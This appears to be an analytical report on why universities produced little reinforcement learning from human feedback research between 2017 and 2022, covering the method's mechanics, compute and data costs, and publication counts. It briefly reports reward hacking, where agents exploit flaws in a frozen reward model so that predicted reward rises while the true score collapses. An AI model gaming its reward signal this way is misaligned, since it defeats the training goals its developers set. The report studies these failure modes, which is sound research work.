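# Why universities did little research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

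## Human feedback training and the competing explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People choose the best of two or more outputs. A separate neural network learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The method suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognize than to define, such as writing a fair summary or a polite and useful answer. RLHF became famous in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had used the method to train it.

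OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that RLHF worked on games and simulated robots, and most of the prominent work over the next five years also came from a few companies. University groups had done much to start the study of learning from preferences, but they wrote few of the best-known RLHF papers and took the subject up in earnest only after ChatGPT. Either academics lacked something the work required, or too few of them wanted the results. A funder who wants academics to study another neglected method has to know which, in order to decide whether to buy them computers or persuade them that the topic is worth their time.

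### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, which in a video game can be based on the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers harder cases, such as a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. If the rule only roughly matches the designer's goal, the robot can satisfy it without doing the job. A person could grade every action instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore fitted a reward function to a small number of human judgements and used it to grade the rest.

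*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from comparisons instead of a given reward. Two groups introduced that approach independently in 2011. Some of that work adjusts behaviour directly from preferences, whereas RLHF, as companies came to practise it, first fits a model of human judgements and then trains a system to score well on it. Separating the two stages lets researchers test the model of human judgements on its own and train the system on material that no person has labelled.

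With language models the process starts from a base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text, before any tuning to instructions or preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives an example of how such a model behaves. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then ran on about the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and the Gregorian calendar. Engineers usually begin by training the base model further on example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning. The loop itself then has four steps:

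1. The current model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. A person reads them and picks the better one. Each such judgement is a comparison.
3. Engineers train a reward model, a network that gives any output a score, to agree with the comparisons.
4. They train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

They can then repeat the process with outputs from the improved model. This is useful because a reward model trained on the old outputs may misjudge new ones that look quite different.

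Researchers deliberately asked people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten, although marks would seem to carry more information. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

Turning comparisons into scores takes a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

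P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so people should choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities, and engineers have to fix the zero of the scale by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set it so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average.

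Reward scores work in the same way as Elo ratings in chess. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

Training the reward model means choosing parameters that give a high probability to the choices people made. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising judgement changes the scores more than an expected one. The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap in scores is large, but a bored or hurried labeller can make one at any gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random.

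The last step needs a brake. A language model trained for nothing except a high score will find odd strings of text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, and later work on language models kept it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which moves the model towards outputs that people seem to prefer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The logarithm of their ratio rises as training makes the output more probable. Its average over the new model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so engineers call the whole term a KL penalty. The number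 β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as probable, the answer loses about 0.3 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 57 per cent of the time.

The penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. It also stops the language model from collapsing onto a single answer. In the 2019 experiments, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because the labellers judged only style.

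Most early work on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this training. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better-than-expected outputs more probable while limiting the size of each update. It needs another network to estimate the expected score, so a full run involves four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model for the penalty, the reward model, and the network that estimates scores. Stiennon and colleagues made the last two the same size as the model in training. The load on a university's machines depends heavily on model size.

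### The releases from 2017 to 2022

Six releases show how the method developed from its first demonstration to the public product. For each, we can ask what a university group already had, what it lacked, and what academics did next.

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics from comparisons of short video clips.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, move the method to text with a version of the language model GPT-2.
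- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, apply it to summaries of Reddit posts.
- Early 2022: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, present InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow written instructions.
- April 2022: Bai and colleagues, at the company Anthropic, train a general dialogue assistant and publish their comparisons on helpfulness.
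- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which it says it trained with InstructGPT's methods and a slightly different way of collecting data.

### What may have been missing

University researchers may have done little of this research because they lacked compute, models, labels or code (a supply-side explanation), or because too few people wanted the results (a demand-side explanation).

Demand can be commercial or scientific, and the two can change independently. Commercial demand is companies' willingness to pay for a method or for people who know it. Scientific demand is the interest of researchers, reviewers and funders, whether or not a product depends on the work. If weak scientific demand kept academics out, RLHF research should have been rare even where it cost little, and should have grown when opinion changed, even without new inputs. If weak commercial demand was the cause, academic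 work should have grown after the first products and job offers appeared. This second prediction is less certain, because a company that badly wants RLHF specialists may also hire them away from universities.

Researchers can also seem uninterested in a topic because they believe the work would cost too much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post, Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train on expensive human evaluations, and so took no interest in the harder problems that would come after it. If they were wrong about the cost, a convincing demonstration should have been enough to change their minds, and one came in 2017.

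The amount of research also doesn't establish how much demand there was for it. A critic commenting on Christiano's post recalls, with the caveat that he may be misremembering, that Christiano argued RLHF was probably not a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people focused on building capable systems would have been working on it. Applied to universities, this reasoning is circular, because it infers low demand from the small amount of work and then uses low demand to explain that small amount. The demand explanation needs separate evidence about what reviewers rewarded, what funders asked for and whom companies hired.

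The compute explanation starts from a well-documented gap between universities and industry. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues studied 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) and found that academic labs' share of the most compute-intensive ones fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that the typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the academics in a 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing.

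None of this evidence is about RLHF in particular, and some of it weakens the case that compute was the obstacle. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 57.4 per cent of the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who responded had been unable to run some experiment for lack of compute, but 36.2 per cent reported no shortage, and a field needs only some well-equipped groups to produce papers. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a demand-side reason for the gap, which is that academics look for novelty and find small improvements in well-explored areas less rewarding than companies do. A study of papers at NLP conferences, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), supports the caution in its title, but it covers only the reception of papers that people managed to write and not the experiments that nobody could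 run.

If compute was the obstacle, academic RLHF should have been common on small models and rarer as models grew. At two bytes per parameter, the four networks of a PPO run take up about one gigabyte if each is the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They take up about 54 gigabytes at 6.7 billion parameters, the largest size in the 2020 summarization work. Training the two networks whose parameters change takes more than another 54 gigabytes. The RTX 3090, a card popular with the academics in the 2024 survey, has 24 gigabytes of memory. A shortage of compute could therefore explain why universities did little RLHF on the larger model, but it is a much weaker explanation for their neglect of the smaller one.

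According to the base-model explanation, academics could have used small models, but the work was not worth the effort. RLHF mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, so comparing sampled answers teaches it little if none of them is good. Lambert says that the base model determines the vast majority of what the final model can do, although he limits this claim to lighter forms of later training. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. If this explanation is right, academics were waiting for a capable model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and train further. Research should then have stayed rare until such a model appeared and increased quickly afterwards, even among groups whose hardware had not changed.

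BERT, a language model that Google released openly in 2018, is a precedent that shows an open model can draw academics in. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT or its close relatives. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. But BERT was immediately useful for tasks the field already cared about, so the count cannot separate the effect of the model's availability from that of existing demand.

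Open weights also make it harder to separate missing compute from a missing base model, because anyone who downloads a trained model gets the result of computation that someone else paid for. A university that could never have afforded to train GPT-3 might have been able to fine-tune a mid-sized model if one had been available. "Missing compute" should therefore mean compute for the RLHF stage, and the cost of training the base model should count under "missing base model".

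A lack of labels, working code and affordable evaluation could also have held academics back. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Stanford University, lists these three as the obstacles to replicating instruction-following systems. It was written after ChatGPT's release, when demand was no longer in doubt, so its list is a fair guide to what an eager academic group still found hard.

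Labels are the easiest cost to estimate, though prices vary widely. Dubois and colleagues simulated 1,000 human judgements with commercial language models for $6 and estimated that human labels would cost about 50 times as much, or $300. At that rate, 60,000 comparisons, roughly the number OpenAI used for summaries, would cost about $18,000, which a funded group could afford. Yet Lambert's *Closed-API vs Open-source continues*, published in Interconnects soon after ChatGPT came out, reported that companies were paying the data firm Surge AI between $100,000 and $1 million for a dataset. That price also covered vetted labellers and quality control. Whether academics needed data of that quality depends on what they wanted to study, and they could have avoided the expense entirely by using published comparisons.

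Code matters because reinforcement learning is notoriously easy to get subtly wrong, and the same Interconnects post lists scarce expertise in it as one reason RLHF suited open groups badly. Published reward models would have helped too, but *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that developers had historically not released theirs.

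Evaluation adds a second, easily overlooked labeling cost. In a game, researchers can use the score to see at no cost whether the agent has improved. Summaries have no true score, so researchers have to pay people to compare the finished model's outputs with a rival model's. Preferably, these are not the people who supplied the training data, because otherwise a model that has merely learned one group's quirks will look like a success.

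### How the cases can test the explanations

If the lack of a single input was the only obstacle, academic work should appear wherever that input was present. If work stayed rare there, the input was not sufficient, though it may still have been necessary. For example, suppose universities ignored a release that needed only a few GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Lack of compute could not then be the only thing that kept them out, but they could still have needed both compute and a good base model.

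Testing whether an input was necessary requires the opposite kind of evidence, which is work done without it. If a university group trained a translation system on human ratings in 2018 without a large pretrained model, then at least some research of this type did not need one. The 2017 work on games and simulated robots is especially informative because it required no language model, the game score could be used for evaluation, and a program that read the score could replace the human labeller. If academics also neglected RLHF in these settings, the lack of open language models cannot be the full explanation.

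Testing these explanations requires defining "capable" and "affordable" before examining the evidence. Otherwise, a defender of the base-model explanation can dismiss any model that universities neglected as too weak. A model can fairly be called capable if its sampled answers differ in ways people care about, so that comparing them is informative. A reasonable limit for affordable compute is four processors for several days, with some allowance for the weaker processors of 2019.

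In this report, "work" on the method, or uptake, means new research by academic groups that uses or studies it, not research that only cites it in passing. This research is harder to search for because the label RLHF became common only around 2021 and 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the 2017 paper used the term preference-based reinforcement learning.

The most serious difficulty in separating the explanations is that several inputs can be necessary at once. If a project needs labels, code and a base model, and these become available in that order over several years, no papers appear until the base model arrives. The base model then looks like the cause, although the labels would have looked like the cause if they had arrived last. Timing can therefore help identify the last obstacle to be removed, but it reveals little about how much the others mattered. Demand is even harder to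 isolate because it tends to be inferred when every input seems to be in place and the research still doesn't happen. If an analysis overlooks a missing input, such as a colleague who knows how to get PPO running, it would mistake that gap for a lack of interest.

Papers also lag the releases that prompt them. A group has to read the work, rebuild it, run its own experiments and get through review. Research on BERT was still growing three years after the model came out. ChatGPT came out only about seven months after Anthropic's dataset, so a shortage of academic papers in that interval is weak evidence for any explanation. A shortage after 2017 or 2020 is stronger evidence.

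Finally, there are only six releases, OpenAI contributed to five of them, and any two differ in more than one respect. The task, the type of model and the method of evaluation all changed between 2017 and 2019. Public interest and the supply of open models rose within months of each other after November 2022, so even the largest change in the record cannot separate the effects of demand and supply unless one can establish which rose first.

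## How much academic work there was

The evidence for the claim that universities neglected RLHF is much stronger for language models than for the subject as a whole. That claim could mean that they published few papers on learning from human preferences, few for the size of the field, or few about language models in particular.

### Preferences outside language

Histories of RLHF can make academic work look scarcer than it was because they tend to follow the work that led to ChatGPT. Lambert says he chose to focus his own history on that work, and he refers readers to a substantial body of other research on learning from preferences. Much of that research concerns control, meaning tasks such as games and robotics in which an agent chooses actions. Control is also the main subject of a survey by Kaufmann and colleagues. It mostly covers papers after 2017, because Wirth and colleagues had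 surveyed the earlier work that year. There was enough new research for long sections on choosing which comparisons to request, training reward models with less feedback, and theory. Some of this research came from companies and some appeared after ChatGPT, so the survey doesn't give a number for academic work before 2023.

Toner and Acharya (2022) made a count before ChatGPT in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used a map that groups scientific papers by their citations to one another. They searched it for groups containing safety keywords, read samples of titles and abstracts, and discarded any group in which less than 40 per cent of the sample seemed relevant. The eight remaining groups held 15,197 papers. The groups on robustness held 6,154 and those on interpretability 5,004,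 which leaves about 4,000 on reward learning, meaning research on how a system can learn what its objective should be. Even if only 40 per cent of these were relevant, there would be about 1,600 papers on reward learning.

Not all of those papers are about RLHF, because the definition also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The count also includes companies' papers. But Toner and Acharya warn that it may miss some reward learning with deep networks, because they left out groups about deep reinforcement learning in general. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) cites their brief as evidence that reward learning was less developed than robustness and interpretability. Reward learning had fewer papers than either, but its groups still held about four-fifths as many as the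 interpretability groups.

### Language models

For language, the most useful count comes from Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), who found 95 relevant papers for *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, and the language section of the preprint server arXiv up to 17 February 2023. They looked for titles that matched at least two keywords from a list that included "human", "feedback", "preferences" and "reinforcement". Removing duplicates left 175 papers. Two of the team then read the abstracts and introductions and kept 57 papers that reported experiments, data or models and tried to adapt language systems to people's preferences or values. The two agreed on 82 per cent of the 70 papers they both assessed. Following up references added another 38 papers.

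Of the 95 papers, 72 train a model to produce text that people prefer or value. The others test existing models or predict people's values from sources such as social media. Twenty-two of the 72 date from 2014 to 2019 and used older kinds of model. The other 50 used large pretrained models, a category that Kirk and colleagues start with BERT and a similar model, ELMo, in 2018.

Of the 50 papers, one is from 2018, five are from 2019, six from 2020, 12 from 2021, 23 from 2022 and three from the first weeks of 2023, according to the dates in the review's references. The literature was therefore tiny when OpenAI published its first experiments on text and was roughly doubling each year by the time ChatGPT appeared.

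Even these numbers overstate the amount of RLHF, because the review covers any use of human feedback or values. Some of the 50 papers fine-tune a model on filtered text, and others only change the prompt. Few of the 22 older papers collected feedback directly from people. Many used a stand-in, such as the sentiment of a user's reply or the similarity between a machine translation and a human one.

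The authorship looks more lopsided towards companies when we count only models trained on people's judgements of their outputs. Kirk and colleagues cite ten papers to illustrate how developers prepare a language model for this kind of training. Company teams led all ten: four from OpenAI, three from DeepMind, two from Anthropic and one from the Chinese company Baidu. Some of these teams used the reward model only to choose among finished outputs, without reinforcement learning. University researchers did contribute to papers that replaced the human judge. For example, a 2018 study from the Technical University of Darmstadt used an automatic score to simulate readers' preferences between summaries.

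The split for all 50 papers would be better evidence than ten papers picked as illustrations, which are not a random sample. Kirk and colleagues recorded whether each paper's authors came from academia, industry or both, but did not report the totals.

Their keyword search of titles also missed many relevant papers. It could find *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, but not *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, a 2017 paper on machine translation that is in the review although its title contains none of the keywords. The team found 38 papers, 40 per cent of the final set, by following references. References lead to papers that other people cite, so both steps could have missed an obscure university paper whose title lacked the keywords. The review therefore probably undercounts academic work more than it undercounts the work of famous companies.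 Kirk and colleagues say that they almost certainly missed some papers. They also left out games and robotics, work that combines text with images, and anything not in English.

The review gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of labellers kept universities out. In most of the 50 papers, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. In Anthropic's April 2022 work, 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the feedback. At least 13 teams did some of the human work themselves, and in one 2022 project two authors wrote the feedback while two others judged the results. A university could recruit this many people, although 20 people working for months can still cost a lot.

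### Citations and keywords

Citations of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues measure attention to it rather than use of its method. The March 2026 edition of a ranking by the website Paper Digest places it 15th in influence among the 679 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2017. But that ranking includes more than three years of interest after ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many people were building on the method in 2019. A paper may also be cited for reasons that have little to do with use. Kirk and colleagues, for example, cite the 2017 paper as an example of the research on games that their review leaves out.

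A search for the term RLHF will miss most earlier work on the same idea, because the label spread late. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports 25 matching preprints on arXiv in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, about 70 times as many. Part of that increase reflects the spread of the label. The search can also pick up papers that merely mention the method, which had become standard practice by 2025. The 2021 figure is still a helpful check on the review, because 25 preprints and the 12 papers that Kirk and colleagues date to that year both suggest that the literature numbered in the tens.

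### The size of the field

A few dozen papers is a small number only if the field was producing many more. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences on machine learning, computer vision and NLP. The number of papers on reinforcement learning rose every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, and the researchers found no break in the trend.

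The number of reinforcement learning papers grew roughly in line with the conferences. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, and the share on reinforcement learning went from about 5.6 per cent to 6.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning was an established speciality throughout the period, so a general shortage of people who could train an agent seems unlikely. But the papers were concentrated at ICLR and NeurIPS, two general machine learning conferences, while many language researchers published at ACL. People with both skills may have been scarce even though each skill was common. The count also includes papers by researchers at companies, so it is only indirect evidence about what universities could do.

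Language-model research was growing much faster. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify papers about large language models from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. The table shows the yearly totals of the papers it identified alongside the dated papers from the review by Kirk and colleagues and the size of the five conferences in the study by Khanbayov and Kurban.

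| Year | Papers training language models on human feedback or values | Language-model papers at 77 conferences | All papers at five AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 503 | 5,438 |
| 2020 | 6 | 1,105 | 6,389 |
| 2021 | 12 | 1,595 | 7,875 |
| 2022 | 23 | 2,027 | 8,733 |

Over the four years there were 46 feedback papers and 5,230 papers on language models, a ratio of about one to 114, or 0.9 per cent. This is not a true share, because many of the feedback papers were preprints that never appeared at any of the 77 conferences, but a separate count gives almost the same result. *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) found 5,752 publications on language models in the Web of Science database up to 20 February 2023, three days after Kirk and colleagues stopped searching. Fifty feedback papers would be about 0.9 per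 cent of that number.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a language-model paper. Xia and colleagues count work on BERT. Fan and colleagues do too, and they also count applications in medicine and engineering. BERT classifies text well but is poorly suited to writing it, so much of this research produced no outputs for a person to compare. Khanbayov and Kurban searched extracted keywords for the phrase "language model" and found fewer than 340 papers a year up to 2022 at the five conferences they studied. The 23 feedback papers of 2022 would equal about 7 per cent of that smaller total.

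Between 2019 and 2022, the number of feedback papers grew by a factor of 4.6, and the number of language-model papers in the wider count grew by a factor of four. Research on training with feedback thus grew at roughly the same rate as research on language models, which was also much smaller in 2019 and 2020, when there were few feedback papers.

AI safety research is another comparison, because several of the people who developed RLHF wanted it for safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, describes safety work as fast-growing but still a tiny part of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, looked at three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The number of safety papers there grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, and their share of all papers grew more than 25-fold. Alignment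 training, the category closest to RLHF, was the second-largest safety topic after interpretability. The conferences had published very little on safety of any kind in 2019, so the scarcity of RLHF papers that year may have had causes not specific to RLHF.

### Who wrote the papers

Universities wrote most NLP papers, so a general lack of academic NLP research does not explain why they did so little on RLHF. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers about 58,700 papers, of which 72 per cent had only academic authors and fewer than 3 per cent had only industry authors. The proportion with at least one industry author stayed below 25 per cent from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 per cent in 2022.

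Companies became more prominent at the leading conferences just as researchers began applying RLHF to text. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found authors from the 100 largest technology companies on 5 per cent of ACL papers from 2013 to 2015 and 20 per cent from 2019 to 2021. At EMNLP, another large NLP conference, the figure rose from 3 per cent to about 25 per cent.

Company papers also had more influence than their number would suggest. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found that industry produced 13.3 per cent of the papers in the ACL Anthology in 2022 but received more than three times that share of the citations that mattered most to other researchers' work. (The 13.3 per cent is well below the 36 per cent above, probably because the studies identified industry papers differently.) The same study found that companies had made nearly all the commonly used pretrained models.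 Universities therefore look less prominent when the field is judged by its most cited papers than when every paper is counted, and this probably affected the reputation of RLHF as well.

For language models, Xia and colleagues ranked institutions by how many papers they published each year. Google was first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also among the leaders. By 2024, Tsinghua University and several other Asian universities had moved to the top. The researchers attribute the early lead to companies' computing resources, private data and investment, and suggest that open models and industry partnerships helped universities catch up, but they tested neither explanation. Ranking single institutions also exaggerates the role of companies. Academic work is spread over hundreds of universities and corporate work over a few large laboratories, so Google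 could lead every year even if universities together wrote most of the papers.

Joint papers make the division between university and company research less clear. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and found that 1,919, or about 9 per cent, had both university and company authors. The share was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Academics led most of these collaborations. Some university researchers could therefore use company resources through a co-author.

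Conference statistics understate industry's dominance in RLHF because they miss papers that did not pass peer review. In the review by Kirk and colleagues, 18 of the 22 older papers had passed peer review, but only 21 of the 50 on large pretrained models clearly had. They note that many influential papers without peer review came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What needs explaining

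Before ChatGPT, researchers were actively publishing on learning from human preferences in areas other than language, and reinforcement learning was a large field that grew every year. So the claim that universities neglected the subject is wrong in its broadest form.

There was little research that trained a language model on people's judgements of its own outputs. The review found 46 papers from 2019 to 2022, from universities and companies combined, that trained large pretrained models on human feedback or values by any method. If it missed two papers for every one it found, the total would be about 140, still under 3 per cent of the language-model papers at the 77 conferences. Only some of the 46 used RLHF, and companies led the ones that became standard references. If RLHF had followed the pattern of NLP as a whole, academics without industry co-authors would have written roughly two-thirds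 of the RLHF papers.

None of these counts separates academic RLHF research on language models from other work, so the number of RLHF papers universities wrote is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of several. The shortfall is clearer among influential papers than among obscure ones.

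## The 2017 experiments in games and simulated robots

The first of the six releases was the easiest for a university to repeat, because Christiano and colleagues trained small neural networks on tasks that reinforcement learning researchers already used. DeepMind announced the work on 12 June 2017 in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), and OpenAI announced it a day later in *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

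### How the agents learned from clips

The team hid the reward from each agent and asked people to judge its behaviour instead. A person watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the team discarded the pair. Most of the judges were contractors with short written instructions. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were to prefer movement to the right and use height to break ties. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

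Long clips take longer to watch, but very short ones waste time because people need a moment to understand any scene. The team therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time rose in proportion to length, and contractors answered in three to five seconds.

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward.
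2. The system selected pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to a person.
3. A reward predictor, which did the job of the reward model, trained on the comparisons collected so far and passed its updated scores back to the agent.

Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When the team gathered them all at the start, the agent in Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally over and over. The predictor had learned only part of what the game rewards from the early comparisons. A person still giving judgements could have marked the endless rallies down.

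The reward predictor was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The system averaged their scores to set the reward. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the person those on which the networks' predictions differed most, because a person's answer adds little information when all three networks already predict it. This difference was only a rough measure of how much information an answer would add, and on some tasks the method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

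### Where the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning

In the eight robot tasks, which included balancing a pole and making a legged robot run, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The team also tried synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip that earned more true reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward, which makes a task easier to learn.

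On most robot tasks, comparisons made by people were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones made by a program. Human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones only for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. However, each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the judgements for two of the eight tasks, so small differences between human and synthetic feedback are weak evidence that either was better.

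Results on the seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agents learned more slowly but eventually got near the same level. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched it. Human judgements usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human judgements could not finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgements worked better than training on the real score. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom earns a point, but the human judges rewarded any progress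 towards overtaking.

These tests all used tasks with a known reward, so that the team could measure success, but the method is meant for tasks without one. In the best-known example, the researchers taught Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. They also taught another robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300. These behaviours had no score, so the evidence consists of videos.

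A second paper from DeepMind and OpenAI, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dealt with games in which an agent exploring at random finds almost nothing to compare. The researchers first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player, then trained it on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found flaws in the reward model that nobody was correcting any more.

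### What a run cost

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run. They rented a machine with 16 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, an Nvidia K80, for about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so the compute cost about $25. Judging 5,000 pairs took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage.

The labels cost this little because people saw only a small part of the agent's training. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps and each clip covered 25, so 5,500 pairs of clips showed people at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6 per cent of the total.

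A publishable experiment takes more than one run, but the cost is still modest. Three runs on each of the seven games would take 21 GPU-days, or a little over five days on four GPUs, and cost about $525. Collecting new human comparisons for every run would add about $750 and 105 hours of judging. A group that could not organise the judging could use synthetic comparisons, which cost nothing.

The agents and reward predictors started from random parameters, not from a base model. For the robot tasks, each predictor network had two layers of 64 units, so it had only thousands of parameters. Code was also soon available. OpenAI's August 2017 post *Gathering human feedback* described software that included a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page where people could compare clips. OpenAI said the whole system was under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents.

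The $25 covers only a run that works, and getting to that point can cost far more. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 work as a side project. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on cloud computing, including 442 hours of graphics processor time, and also used a university's cluster. He spent most of his time debugging. One mistake in how he scaled the rewards and images took a couple of months to find because the reward predictor's accuracy looked fine. Settings he believed were sound worked in only one run out of three.

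Rahtz wrote his own version, so someone who started from OpenAI's code would probably have avoided part of this. His total is also small compared with a research grant, and 442 hours is only about 18 GPU-days. His account adds to the footnote by showing that the work took skill and patience. A group without experience in reinforcement learning might well have given up, but many groups had that experience.

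Explanations based on a lack of compute or models are therefore weakest for the 2017 work. If universities had ignored it, the reason would have to be a lack of interest or expertise.

### What academics did with it

Some university roboticists were already working on the same problem, because people find it hard to score a robot's movements numerically or to demonstrate a task by steering an arm with many joints. In July 2017, a month after the OpenAI and DeepMind announcements, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues presented a way to learn a robot's reward from comparisons. Bıyık and Sadigh developed the method further at Stanford University in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).

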